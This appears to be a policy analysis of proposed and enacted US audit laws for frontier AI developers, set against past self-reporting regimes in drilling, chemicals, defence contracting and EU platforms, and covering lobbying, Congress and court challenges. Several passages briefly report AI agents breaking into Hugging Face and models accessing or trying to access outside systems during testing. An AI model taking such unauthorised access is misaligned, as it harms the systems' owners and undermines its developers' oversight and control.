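The Illinois audit looks uncomfortably like Gujarat's old system. It improves on that system by letting the public see a redacted report, but unlike Gujarat, Illinois sets no limit on how long one auditor can serve the same company. The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. A re-check could therefore start from that report, but the law doesn't assign anyone to do one.

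The FRONTIER Act borrows more from the schemes that worked. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a verifier must tell officials within seven days if new information overturns an earlier favourable finding. Officials can order a fresh assessment after a serious incident, or to check whether the developer has fixed a problem. State attorneys general can sign up to receive the verifiers' reports and can sue developers themselves, so enforcement wouldn't depend entirely on the federal government. The biggest weakness is still that developers can choose their own verifiers.

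Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat experiment at modest cost. A state office could draw each developer's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, collect the fee from the developer to pay the auditor, and hire a second team to repeat a fifth of the checks. If the auditors' work cost $3.6 million per developer, as in the earlier estimate, the repeat checks would add about $720,000. Finding enough firms for the draw would be harder, because only two or three might remain after the state removed those with ties to a developer.

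## How other self-reporting regimes became compulsory checks, and how some were reversed

Governments have often let an industry report on itself for years before requiring an outside check, and have sometimes cancelled the check before it began. They have required or tried to require such checks for offshore drilling, chemical plants, American defence contractors, large online platforms, European sustainability reports and hiring software in New York City. The Enron scandal and the 737 MAX crashes led Congress to tighten existing checks, which is probably easier than creating new ones.

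### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published recommendations for managing safety on offshore platforms. Operators could choose whether to follow them, and those that did assessed their own compliance. In June 2009 the federal regulator proposed making parts of the recommendations compulsory. BP replied that it opposed such extensive and prescriptive rules.

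Ten months later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP, killing 11 workers. The regulator made the whole practice compulsory that October. It probably could act within six months because it already had a draft. But the rule still let operators use their own staff as auditors. A second rule, in 2013, required an accredited outsider to lead each audit from June 2015, five years after the explosion.

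The audits remained in place through the first Trump administration, which loosened some of the other rules that followed the spill. In 2019 it dropped a plan for the regulator to approve the organisations that verify blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency. Operators still had to use an independent third party, but it would not need the regulator's approval.

A draft law can therefore matter even if it stalls. If an AI accident killed people next year, Congress could start from the text of the FRONTIER Act. If Congress rushed, it might also copy the text's weaknesses, much as the first drilling rule let companies audit themselves.

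### Thirty years of self-audits at chemical plants

Since 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to audit their own compliance every three years. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. President Obama ordered agencies to improve chemical safety that August, but the EPA took until January 2017 to issue a final rule requiring a third-party audit after a reportable accident. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* notes that the rule appeared a week before President Trump's first inauguration.

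An industry coalition petitioned against the rule the next month. The explosion had also become a weaker argument for the rule, because the chemical that exploded, ammonium nitrate, was not on the EPA's list of regulated substances, and federal investigators had said in May 2016 that someone set the fire deliberately. According to the EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency paused key provisions and most never took effect. The EPA repealed the audit requirement in December 2019.

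The Biden administration restored the audits in March 2024, with a start date of May 2027. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to remove them again. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* describes how each reversal followed a change of party in the White House. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the latest reversal as a proposal.

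EPA's proposed *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) offers two options. The first would repeal the audits. The second would keep them for ten years at plants that have two reportable accidents within five years, and would collect data on whether the audits help.

The EPA's main argument is that it has no figures showing that outside audits improve compliance more than self-audits do. That's true, but the EPA is partly responsible, because it repealed the first version of the requirement before any plant had to comply. It also concedes that some plants audit themselves badly, and that outside audits have brought a "clear direct benefit" when it has required them in legal settlements, which it intends to keep doing.

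The second option would produce only fairly weak evidence. From 2019 to 2023, 57 plants had more than one accident, so the trial might cover about 114 plants in a decade. But every plant that qualified would get an audit, so the EPA would have no similar unaudited plants to compare them with. The EPA could fix this by choosing at random which qualifying plants get an audit.

Requiring an audit only after a second accident also means the audit comes too late to help prevent that accident. Of 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 279 had another within ten years. The EPA stresses the other 65%, for which an audit after the first accident might have been a distraction. Its proposal would also drop a rule that stops auditors from taking a job with the plant's owner for two years. The EPA worries that this rule deters scarce experts, but without it an auditor could be hoping for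 a job with the owner while writing the report.

The EPA estimates that repealing the audits would save companies up to $7.5 million a year, about 3% of the savings from the whole proposal, so cost is a weak explanation for the move to repeal them. Most of the savings, about $169 million a year, would come from no longer requiring some plants to adopt safer technology. The audits were part of a package that industry had much stronger reasons to oppose. Legislators who want AI audits to last might do better to pass them separately from more expensive requirements.

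### Defence contractors and their own security scores

The Pentagon began with much better evidence that self-reporting had failed. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security controls. At first they vouched for their own compliance. In early 2018 Chinese hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor, including material on submarine warfare. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors weren't consistently applying the required controls.

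A later case shows how wrong a self-assessment could be. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In 2022 a consultant hired by the company put the score at −142. MORSECORP left the higher score in the government's records for almost another year, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a federal fraud claim.

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to have outside assessors check contractors' security. Officials published the first version in January 2020 and cut it back in November 2021, after small businesses complained about the cost. The programme then stayed largely on hold until late 2024 while officials finished the regulations, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations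 for Government Contractors* (2025) gives 10 November 2025 as the start of the first phase, which mostly relied on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, outside assessments were due to become the norm for new contracts involving sensitive information.

On 13 July 2026, four months before that date, the Pentagon suspended them. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), it blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. SecurityWeek reports that officials also cited a shortage of approved assessors.

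Regulatory Oversight (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, or 12% of a year's sales for a firm with $5 million in annual revenue. The Pentagon's 2024 estimate for a small firm was about $105,000, but it left out the cost of security measures that contractors were already required to take.

Roughly 80,000 companies would have needed an outside check under the Pentagon's CMMC rules, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). Certificates last three years, so assessors would eventually have had to complete about 27,000 assessments a year. The Illinois law on frontier AI would require far fewer, because it covers only a few companies, all of them large.

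CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, found that only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for the outside audits, Poireault reports. Yet those audits would have tested the same 110 controls that contractors had been promising to meet for years. Some firms may have had good security and poor paperwork, but many had probably claimed more than they could prove. Dave Schroeder, who directs national security initiatives at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks the Pentagon suspended the audits because too few contractors were ready. If he is right, widespread failure to meet the old rule helped to stop officials from checking compliance with it.

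According to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, the Pentagon has suspended only one way of verifying compliance, outside assessment. Officials must remove the outside-assessment terms from contracts that already include them. Contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves, the government will inspect a selected few, and a false score can still lead to a fraud case.

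SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its review by September, and that over half supported the pause. Kirsten Davies, the official in charge, wants a scheme that relies less on checking a company at a single moment. According to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), her task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in October, but the outside checks were still on hold in December.

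The programme now has defenders with money at stake. A Florida assessment firm has sued, saying that the Pentagon bypassed public rulemaking when it paused the audit requirements (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). In a survey by Redspin, which sells assessments, most responding contractors had their certificate or were still working towards one (MeriTalk, *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin has a reason to publicise that result, and contractors that had given up on certification may have been less likely to answer.

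### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union moved faster with social media and search engines. In October 2018 Google, Facebook, Twitter and others signed a voluntary code on disinformation and began reporting on their own efforts. In September 2020 the European Commission concluded that the reports lacked common measures and that outsiders didn't have the data to check them. That December it proposed the Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022.

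Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. An audit firm can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell it related services in the year before or after the audit.

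The first audit period began in August 2023, before the Commission had finished its detailed rules for auditors. Large accounting firms took on most of the work anyway, and the public could read the first reports in late 2024. This is good evidence against the trade associations' claim that an audit law must wait for standards and an auditing profession, at least where only about 20 companies need an audit.

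The results are harder to judge. Many of the first reports found breaches, so the auditors weren't simply approving their clients. But some gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, which were among the most disputed. The Commission also didn't need an audit to find its most prominent target, X (formerly Twitter). It opened that case in December 2023, months before X's first audit was due, and fined the company €120 million two years later.

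### Fewer assured sustainability reports

A 2014 EU law made large companies report on their environmental and social effects, starting with reports published in 2018. Member countries could require an outside check of the contents, but most did not. Investors complained that they couldn't compare or trust the reports. In December 2022 the EU passed a tougher law that would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. It required "limited assurance", in which an auditor states that it has found no sign of a material error. The EU planned to consider later whether to require "reasonable assurance", a more thorough check like the one for financial accounts.

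The first companies published assured reports in 2025. By then European leaders were worried about competitiveness, and in February the Commission proposed cutting the rules back. The EU first postponed reporting by two years for companies that hadn't yet started. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to cover only companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which removed most of the 50,000 companies originally covered. They kept limited assurance for those still covered and dropped the plan for reasonable assurance.

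The EU kept the check but gave up on making it more thorough. Legislators who require compliance audits of AI developers now, hoping to add adequacy assessments later, take a similar risk. The assessments may be as hard to pass into law as the audits were, and opponents may use the debate to reopen the audit requirement.

### Bias audits that few employers posted

New York City skipped the self-reporting stage. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that screen job applicants with software to have it independently audited for bias every year, post the results and tell candidates about the software (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

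In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Some of the other 373 may have complied, because the law covers only software that largely drives the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit report therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or had nothing to audit.

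City officials had the same trouble. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the city had particular difficulty when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

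Illinois will probably avoid this failure because its attorney general can list the few companies that meet the law's thresholds and check each one's website for an audit. But poor audits are much harder to notice than missing ones, and New York's officials struggled to notice even the missing ones.

### Triggers and delays

The table counts from the first self-reporting, voluntary or compulsory, to the first outside checks. The years in brackets count from the trigger.

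| Case | Self-reporting began | Trigger for change | Outside check began | Years | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore drilling | 1993 (voluntary) | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | June 2015 | 22 (5) | Audits led by outsiders |
| Chemical plants | 1996 | Explosion in West, Texas, 2013 | Never; currently due in May 2027 | 30 so far (13) | Self-audits, and outside audits in some legal settlements |
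| Defence contractors | End of 2017 | Data theft in 2018 and a critical official report in 2019 | Due in November 2026, but suspended | 9 so far (7) | Self-assessment and a few government inspections |
| Large online platforms | 2018 (voluntary) | The Commission's critical review, 2020 | 2023–24 | 6 (4) | Annual audits |
| EU sustainability reports | 2018 | Investors' complaints, with no single event | 2025 | 7 | Limited assurance for far fewer companies |
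| Hiring software in New York City | None | Worry about biased software, with no single event | July 2023 | None | The law, with weak enforcement |

By the same measure, the shift to compulsory checks would be quick for frontier AI. If Illinois's audits begin on time in January 2028, they will start about four and a half years after companies made their first pledges at the White House. No accident forced the change either, as Governor Pritzker signed the law just before the Hugging Face break-in.

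An accident seems neither necessary nor sufficient for checks to become compulsory. The EU required audits of platforms without one, and the explosion in Texas has not yet led to any routine outside audits. In two of the cases, a critical official review came before the change, and governments can carry out such a review without waiting for a fatal accident. California's first summary of AI incidents could serve as one if it shows that developers' reports lack detail.

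Officials who reversed course mostly cancelled or delayed checks that had not started. The Pentagon acted four months before outside assessments became routine, the EPA repealed its first audit rule before any plant had to comply, and the EU began by postponing the requirements for companies that had yet to report. The drilling and platform audits, which companies had already been through, have lasted.

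This could be because a check gains supporters once it is working, such as the Florida assessment firm, and because companies that have already paid to set it up have less to gain from repeal. But governments may also allow the longest delays for the most unpopular checks, which would be in danger anyway. Six cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Either way, the year and a half between the Illinois law's signing and its first audits gives auditors time to prepare and opponents time to fight it. Unlike the Pentagon's scheme, the Illinois audit duty is in a statute, so no official can suspend it with a memo.

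### Industries that still report on themselves

All six industries are on the list because a government changed their rules or tried to, so we can't tell from them how often self-reporting leads to outside checks. Some well-known regimes have relied on self-reporting for decades.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles under a 1966 law. They don't need the government or an independent laboratory to approve a new model before they sell it, as they would in Europe. The system has survived several scandals. After faulty Firestone tyres were linked to more than 200 deaths, Congress kept self-certification and passed a law in 2000 that mainly made companies report more about defects.

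A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Congress responded two years later by requiring American factories to disclose the toxic chemicals they release. Factories still calculate most of these figures themselves, often from estimates, and no law requires them to hire an outsider to verify the totals.

Congress required more self-reporting after the Bhopal disaster and the Firestone tire failures, although Deepwater Horizon alone would suggest that deadly accidents end self-reporting. All three cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how likely either outcome is for AI, but Bhopal and Firestone suggest that a stronger disclosure law would be an ordinary response to the next AI accident.

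Self-certification of cars may also have lasted because the government can check the product without the company's help. Federal testers buy cars from dealers and crash them, and the government can order a recall if a car fails. Officials could do much the same with a released AI model, but not with one that a developer uses only in-house.

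## Whether audit laws can pass and survive in the United States

An audit bill has to get past lobbyists, Congress or a state legislature, an executive who can veto it, and finally the courts. Companies and donors usually get involved first, and those in AI disagree with each other more than those in most industries do.

### Money on both sides

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors.

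Two rival networks did most of the election spending. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit tied to Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

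The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. He lost, although Public First spent more supporting him than Leading the Future spent opposing him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an author of the law without getting a nominee who opposed it. Other legislators could still conclude that sponsoring an AI bill invites a multimillion-dollar campaign against them.

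That threat looked weaker by November. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, but it was such a good year for Democrats that these losses are weak evidence about the effect of the money.

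Lobbying continues between elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Given Public First's spending, that is wrong about elections. It is hard to check for lobbying because the totals don't show whether a company lobbied for or against regulation.

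### Why a developer would ask to be audited

Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment. Six days later he told lawmakers that OpenAI supported the audit provision of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require outside audits and, for the largest companies, licensed verifiers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind, although OpenAI backed only parts of the bill.

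A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Yet OpenAI's Lehane lists "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation among the things the company has supported. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI accepts state audits of whether a company follows its own rules but wants only the federal government to require technical judgements about danger. Lehane says the company prefers federal rules for technical assessments because Washington can set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

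Lehane argues that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it. He was writing seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when the company's own assurances were less credible than usual. OpenAI could gain some trust by hiring auditors voluntarily, but then it alone would risk an embarrassing report, whereas a mandate would expose its rivals to the same risk.

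**Uniform rules.** OpenAI hopes states will copy each other's laws until Congress adopts the common version. If five states required incompatible audits, at the $5 million each estimated earlier, a developer would pay $25 million a year, which OpenAI could easily afford. It would lose much more if one state ordered it to stop training a model, so it probably wants uniform rules more because of stricter proposals like those in California's AB 1 than because of audits.

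The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) points out that well-resourced labs already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. It is reasonable to suspect that the rules would burden OpenAI's rivals, but Lehane wants them to exempt startups, as the state laws and the FRONTIER Act do. The rivals most burdened would be large developers with weak safety programmes, such as xAI, and the laws are partly meant to make those companies improve.

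A company also gives up little by endorsing a bill that is about to pass anyway. OpenAI announced its support for California's bills on independent verification and auditor standards only after the legislature had passed them. Meanwhile, Leading the Future used Brockman's money to campaign against state AI rules. The Next Web stresses that the money is his, not the company's, and that both positions make sense if what matters is which state rules pass.

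Anthropic's support is also complicated. In October, a draft AI bill leaked from the company drew a backlash and put Anthropic on the defensive (Gold 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

### Why Congress didn't vote in 2026

Illinois passed its law in eight weeks, partly because almost no legislators voted against it. Governor Pritzker said when he signed it that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). But lobbying only partly explains why Congress has done so little.

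By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson, who controlled what reached the floor, said of the companies that week, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes both men.

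The Senate Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on an unreleased AI bill. OpenAI favoured the Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed a light-touch approach and letting a weak federal standard override state laws.

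In the House too, Democrats objected mainly to overriding state laws. House Democrats rejected Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which included a three-year freeze on state laws, within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The July bill narrowed the override, but in mid-September Roll Call still attributed the three-year freeze to the bill and reported that the freeze put off some Democrats and safety advocates.

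### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The FRONTIER Act and every other unfinished bill will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

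Democrats will then choose which bills get hearings and votes. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promises to "rein in Big Tech" (Bracy 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). Cantwell, who would normally take over Senate Commerce, has called for strong federal standards with independent testing. Committees will also be able to subpoena developers' records. That could give Congress the kind of critical official review that came before compulsory checks in defence contracting and on European platforms.

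But the sponsors of the existing plans want to give the work to different parts of the government:

| Plan | Main sponsors | Who would check or control developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Private auditors and verifiers, with the Commerce Department licensing the verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Outsiders whom the sponsors have not yet specified |
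| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | The Energy Department, through its own tests |
| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu and Moran | The Department of Homeland Security, which could order a model's shutdown |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Thune and Klobuchar | Not yet public |

Several committees could therefore claim jurisdiction, and each would have reason to prefer its own bill. Democrats are also divided. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to curb superintelligence and halt new data centres, while Representative Scott Peters, a moderate, calls the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". Legislators who want to stop a technology may see auditing it as a distraction.

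The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most bills. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, on the morning after the election, that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to pass a bill, which looks achievable, since Hawley has already sponsored one.

President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, as *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on Hashim's numbers Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, assuming everyone voted. Because so many Republicans would have to defy a president of their own party, a federal audit law probably needs either his support or a place in a larger bill that he can't easily refuse, such as the annual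 defence bill.

Trump has wanted Congress to override state AI laws since 2025, so he would be most likely to sign an audit bill that included an override. Before the election, Democrats might have had to accept one to get audits through a Republican Congress. Now they have the votes to leave it out, but they may still have to include it to get Trump's signature.

### A federal ceiling or a federal minimum

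Congress has refused once to override state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. A 2025 budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

Trump tried another approach with an executive order on 11 December 2025, which directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, for example for unlawfully regulating interstate commerce. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a legislative proposal for Congress.

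An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can preempt one. SB 53 and the Illinois law therefore remain in force unless a court or Congress stops them. The order could still discourage a state from passing a new law if its governor doesn't want to fight the Justice Department or lose federal money.

If Congress passes an audit law, it can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a minimum, which lets them add stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act sets a ceiling for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, while the SAFE AI outline sets a minimum.

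| | Federal ceiling | Federal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The Illinois audit | Ends | Continues |
| A stricter state law, such as California's AB 1 | Barred where it covers the same subjects | Allowed |
| If Washington never licenses a verifier | Nobody has to judge whether safeguards are adequate | A state can require its own assessment |
| What a developer must follow | One set of rules | The federal rules and any stricter state ones |

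Supporters of a federal ceiling can fairly say that it's a good trade on paper, because the states would give up very little today. Illinois has the only compulsory audit, which hasn't begun and doesn't test whether a company's safeguards are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would replace it with a similar audit and add an assessment of whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate.

The objection is that states would also give up the power to pass later laws. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety, and it could easily leave a weak one unchanged for a decade. The coalition of advocacy groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September asked Congress not to give up "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI). The comparison with the Pentagon's suspended security audits supports the coalition, because the override of state law would take effect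 at once, while a hostile or underfunded Commerce Department could fail to carry out the federal checks.

Congress could remove most of that risk by letting state audits continue until the federal ones had started, as AVERI has asked. It could also give the override an expiry date. Developers would face only a few years of duplicate audits under either approach. If a sponsor refused both, it would be hard to believe their claim that they wanted the audits more than the override.

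### What a court challenge would look like

No company or trade group appears to have sued to block SB 53, RAISE or Illinois's SB 315. The leading developers would have been the most obvious plaintiffs, but two of them endorsed the Illinois law. NetChoice, which often sues states over technology laws, called the Illinois law's audits theatre. The first audit isn't due for another year, so NetChoice could still sue before then.

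xAI has challenged other state laws. In December 2025 it sued over a California act that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing among other things that the act compels speech. A federal judge refused to block the act in March 2026. In April xAI sued Colorado over its law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side. The administration is therefore willing to attack state AI laws in court, but Colorado's law regulated what AI systems do, so the case tells us little about audits.

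The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel companies to speak. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Requirements to give opinions are harder to defend. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because those parts forced the companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

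A company's account of how dangerous its model is looks more like an opinion than a statement that it ran its biology test on 3 March, so California's disclosure law may be more open to legal challenge than an audit on this point. Letting an auditor read test logs doesn't make the company say anything. The weak point in Illinois is the developer's duty to publish the auditor's findings, since a developer could argue that the state is forcing it to circulate criticism it disputes.

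A case about minerals from Congolese war zones suggests how courts might resolve that argument. Federal rules made companies investigate where their minerals came from, file reports, and state whether their products had been "found to be DRC conflict free". In 2014 and 2015 an appeals court in Washington struck down the requirement to make that statement but left the investigations and reports in place. If a court did the same in Illinois, the audits would continue but the public might not see them. Legislators could guard against this by having the auditor or the state publish the findings, as New York's S10373 would.

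**Interstate commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts read this as also limiting what states can do. A state can't favour local firms or burden interstate trade clearly more than the local benefits justify. Most large developers are based in California, so a challenger to an Illinois audit law would argue that Illinois is regulating how Californians run their laboratories.

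The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. Illinois doesn't favour local developers, and an audit costing at most about 1% of a company's revenue is a small burden. AB 1 would be easier to attack, because a California order to stop training a model would affect customers in every state.

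The Illinois audit would therefore probably survive most of a legal challenge. A temporary injunction is a bigger danger than a final defeat because it could delay the first audits past January 2028, and governments have found such checks easiest to cancel before they begin.

### Mythos, accidents and the polls

Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, changed the politics of AI regulation more than any earlier model had. The White House, which had opposed AI rules, considered reviewing models before release, then settled in June for voluntary access. Mythos probably had this effect because officials could picture the harm. A model that finds thousands of flaws in widely used software is an immediate threat to banks and power companies, whereas loss of control had seemed speculative to many officials.

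It's less clear that Mythos helped the Illinois audit requirement. The bill's first floor amendment came about a month after the Mythos announcement, but legislators in three states had been discussing outside audits before Mythos existed.

The summer's accidents moved opinion further. According to The Next Web, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accessed or tried to access outside systems during testing. Lehane says the recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to endorse some bills it had not backed before. The accidents led to AB 1 in California. In Washington, where the president had to be persuaded, they led to promises by the companies and an instruction to report incidents.

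Public opinion favours regulation, but poll results depend on how the questions are worded. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, to developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. About 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests. The first question is unusually useful because it includes a drawback of regulation. But neither question covered whether the law should make developers pay for an outside audit, or whether a federal audit requirement would be worth losing state laws, and few people have an opinion on either issue.

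Voters feel more strongly about data centres. A more recent Gallup poll, cited by Campaign Legal Center, found 70% opposed to building them in their area, and in November voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This opposition helps an audit bill a little, because it makes siding with AI companies riskier for politicians. But it could also lead Congress to focus on electricity prices or data centres instead of audits, since a bill on either would please more voters.

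### Forecasts for 2027

On 4 November 2026, Hashim predicted that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. It would require the most powerful models to be tested and approved, and it would override less state law than the FRONTIER Act would. He thinks Trump may sign it because the defeat could cost his advisers their influence and because AI companies are softening their opposition. He gives no probability and admits that nothing is certain with Trump.

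For the prediction to come true, the House must pass such a bill in 2027, the Senate must find 60 votes for it, and Trump must sign it. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance of a law is 18%. If each step has an 80% chance, it is 51%. These numbers are guesses, but expecting the law requires high confidence in every step, and Hashim's timetable of a few months makes it even less likely. Trump would be more likely to sign a weaker bill that kept compliance audits and overrode state laws, but Democrats would be less likely to support it.

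Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), but the fall is weak evidence about the odds of an audit law, which would cost the companies very little. Investors had a far better reason to sell that week, when Goldman Sachs warned of temporary bans on data centres that could affect about 45% of planned American capacity.

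Klaassen and colleagues think the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. New state audit laws may well pass before any federal standard does. Democrats also won governorships, attorney general posts and several state legislative chambers, and the lawyer David Stauss told Bracy that stalled AI bills could be reconsidered. He also recalled that the Trump administration had helped kill bills in Utah and Florida, and wondered whether it would be able to do so again in 2027. It probably has less influence over Democrats in Albany or Sacramento, where the next audit bills are likely to come up.
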